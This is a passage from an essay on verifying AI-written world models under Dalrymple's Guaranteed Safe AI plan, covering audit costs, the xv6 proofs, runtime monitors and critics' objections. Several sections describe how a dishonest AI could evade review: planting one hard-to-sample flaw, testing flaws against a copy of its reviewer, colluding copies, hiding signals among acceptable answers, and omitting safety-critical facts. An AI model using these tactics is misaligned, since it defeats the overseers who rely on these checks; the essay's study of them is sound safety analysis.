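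This saving doesn't extend to a world model, because the model is part of the statement. If an AI system wrote a model with 100 million lines, reading it at 200 lines an hour would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years. A government or a large company could pay for that. By comparison, Cyc took about 2,000 person-years to build. If a tenth of the lines changed each year, 25 people would have to read full-time to keep up.

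But people who read a flaw don't always notice it. If a model of 100 million lines has one serious flaw per 10,000 lines and readers catch 90% of them, 1,000 of the 10,000 flaws remain. The agents' design notes for xv6 ran to 165,505 lines and would take more than 800 hours to read, so it is understandable that the researchers missed a bullet point.

### Cheaper audits and dishonest authors

Auditors who read a small random sample of the model could estimate its overall quality, but they would probably miss a single planted flaw. A 1% sample is a million lines and would take 5,000 hours to read. If 10,000 honest mistakes were scattered through the model, the sample would contain about 100 of them, enough for a good estimate. But an AI system trying to get a dangerous action approved may need to plant only one flaw, and a 1% sample misses a single flawed line 99% of the time. To have a 95%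 chance of reading that line, auditors would have to read 95% of the model. They can do somewhat better by tracing which definitions the safety theorem depends on, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did, and reading only those.

AI reviewers can read an entire world model. In the xv6 project, one agent spent two days revising a flawed design without success. Two other agents then reviewed it in about ten rounds over a few hours, and each round exposed problems that none of them had found alone. This suggests that AI review can help catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest author can choose flaws that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer misses 1% of possible flaws and the author can test 500 of them on a copy of the reviewer, there is a 99% chance that the author finds at least one that the reviewer misses, assuming independence. Keeping the reviewer secret makes this harder. But if the reviewer is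 a copy of the author, it may share the author's aims and not report the flaws it finds.

Independent rewrites are a stronger check. Two AI systems write the model separately, and a proof checker confirms that both versions give the same predictions for every input, so a flaw goes unnoticed only if it appears in both. In Philipp's experience, one agent swapped two items in the recipe for a secret key, and every proof passed because no specification covered the recipe. The mistake was discovered only when the software failed to communicate with OpenSSH, which other people had written. Tests by the same agent could have repeated the mistake.

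But two copies of one AI system could plant the same flaw without communicating, much as two friends might choose the same meeting place. Even honest AI systems would rarely produce equivalent models of a hospital, because they would choose different variables and levels of detail. People would have to settle the disagreements, and an AI system could argue persuasively for the wrong model.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests another defence for solutions that an AI system proposes, which is to require the system to prove that its solution is correct and the only one possible. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it one bit of influence. If 1,024 solutions are acceptable, its choice among them can carry 10 bits, enough to hide a short signal. This defence doesn't work well for the world model, because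 no single version is uniquely correct. The post therefore advises against fully automating the modelling and recommends that human experts write models with help from narrow AI systems.

### Comparing the model with the world

The most direct way to check a model against the world is to test its predictions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short programs on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated chip, and proved that their hardware model allows each result they observed. This is the right condition for a guarantee, because a proof that covers everything the model allows also covers reality, as long as nothing happens that the model excludes.

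Tests can expose such an exclusion but can't show that there isn't one. The test system may also differ from the real one. For example, the emulator starts with a memory setting turned on that the official processor specification turns off by default. xv6 had always run on the emulator, so nobody had noticed that it would fail on hardware that followed the specification. When a proof failed, the researchers discovered that the specification was also flawed, because it let one core restore a memory entry that another core had deleted.

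Good predictions also don't guarantee safe decisions. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, so its model predicts a clear path. A model can include everything a robot needs for its task and still lack a fact needed to tell a safe action from a dangerous one. A dishonest AI system writing the model could deliberately leave out such a fact, choosing one that matters only in situations testers are unlikely to create.

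Deliberately cautious models reduce the errors caused by what engineers don't know. If engineers don't know how hot a component will get, the model can include just an upper limit, such as 50 degrees, and the proof has to hold for every temperature up to that limit. The limit is imprecise but can still be correct. Such models can be both correct and useful, as those of aircraft and of the warehouse cart show, although a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismissed the idea as laughable. Another commenter asked what a cautious model of human psychology would look like. This objection is harder to answer, as the earlier example of a system that talks to people showed.

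A runtime monitor can check for danger after deployment. In one design, it checks only that a simple backup can still take over from a capable controller that nobody fully trusts. Suppose the untrusted controller is a neural network driving a cart towards a shelf at 2 metres per second, and the monitor makes a decision every half second. Full braking stops the cart within 1 metre, ignoring reaction time. At 2.5 metres from the shelf, the monitor leaves the network in control, because the cart will still be able to stop at the next decision, 1.5 metres away. At 1.5 metres, it switches to the backup, which brakes, because another half second of driving would leave only 0.5 metres. The verifier therefore doesn't have to predict the network's long-term behaviour.

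The monitor can also switch to the backup when sensor readings diverge from the model's predictions, as Ammann suggested. This check is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests whether the model is still accurate. The commenter who dismissed cautious models argued instead that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.

Monitors work best when errors build up gradually and the system has a safe state to return to. A cart can brake safely, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and no backup can recall a virus after its release. A monitor that checks once a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, will stop the system needlessly about every 12 days. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but delays its response to real errors.

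### Objections to Dalrymple's plan

Critics of Dalrymple's plan have asked how a world model could account for software flaws that nobody has discovered. Even a guarantee that a screen correctly shows which programs are running seems to require knowledge of every flaw in the computer. Supporters reply that the verifier can reject any action it can't show to be harmless, without knowing what the flaw is. The xv6 project is better evidence that some of these flaws are avoidable. Its theorem shows that any program a user runs in a restricted mode can't corrupt the kernel or change any file that wasn't already open to it. But the proof doesn't rule out programs leaking information to each other, and Linux is thousands of times larger than xv6.

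Another critic doubted that anyone could build a provably safe factory for making robots, which they considered close to the minimum for the plan to be useful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that a specification can list the conditions a system must avoid without describing everything people want. For machines behind a fence, this seems achievable with methods like those used for the cart. The robots that leave the factory are a much harder problem, because their safety depends on what people do with them. There is also little practical evidence either way, and a supporter who reviewed the plan's progress was most concerned about the lack of prototypes.

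Dalrymple's plan would model the world down to quantum chemistry. A researcher who had worked on such simulations for years objected that simulating a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. A grain of sand one millimetre wide has a billion billion times that volume. One proposed reply is to use a specialised learned model, like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. But then the guarantee depends on a trained network, and someone has to bound its error. The alternative is to reject any plan whose safety depends on chemistry that the model can't bound. That would hardly affect warehouse work, but it would rule out much of the research people want from advanced AI.

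### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers verified software for the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars, but nobody proved that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

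Martinez Suñe replied that Dalrymple and colleagues don't promise a failure rate of zero, since a specification can limit the probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but such a limit still depends on the world model.

Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Data would also be a problem, since a scan of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a safety bound doesn't need such detail. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists could check whether any of its proteins can help it through the outer membrane of a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious model.

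This answer reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The full scheme is, by the post's own account, beyond current capabilities, and infection isn't the only way that DNA can cause harm. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the biology and quantum chemistry such proposals require are far beyond the state of the art. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

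Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it would not help with modelling until it was superhuman, which would be too late. The reply in the post was that AI systems already assisted programmers and would soon assist modellers. The evidence since then supports both sides. Agents have become far better at proofs and at writing models of simple games, but the xv6 agents still needed people to choose the abstractions.

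Dickson's last objection is that nobody can easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The proposed remedy combines cryptographic signatures with tamper-resistant hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich removed part of the problem by proving their theorem about the exact bytes that the computer loads, so users don't have to trust the compiler, though they still have to trust the chip.

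The supporters' post recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other systems that science understands well, and describes it as unpromising for chatbots. The commenter who asked about psychology wanted to know what share of valuable work AI systems that could manipulate people could still do if developers limited them to formally verifiable tasks. The post doesn't estimate that share.

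### What each route leaves on trust

The table compares four ways to obtain a world model. All of them also require trust in the proof checker, the sensors and the machine that runs the system.

| World model | What people can prove | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, and nobody has read it | Limits on its outputs for precisely defined inputs, if the network is simple enough; with test data, a statistical bound on its error | Future situations resemble the test data, and the outputs track the things they are supposed to measure |
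| Trained and interpreted | Accuracy bounds for very small networks; the correctness of an extracted program that has an independent specification | The unexplained parts do no harm, and the internal states refer to what their labels suggest |
| Written by hand | A policy meets the safety specification inside the model, even if the policy is opaque and a filter controls its actions | The authors included everything that matters and chose realistic limits |
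| Written by an AI system | The same as for a handwritten model, potentially on a much larger scale | The formal statements mean what people intended, the model omits nothing important, and reviewers would have caught a planted flaw |
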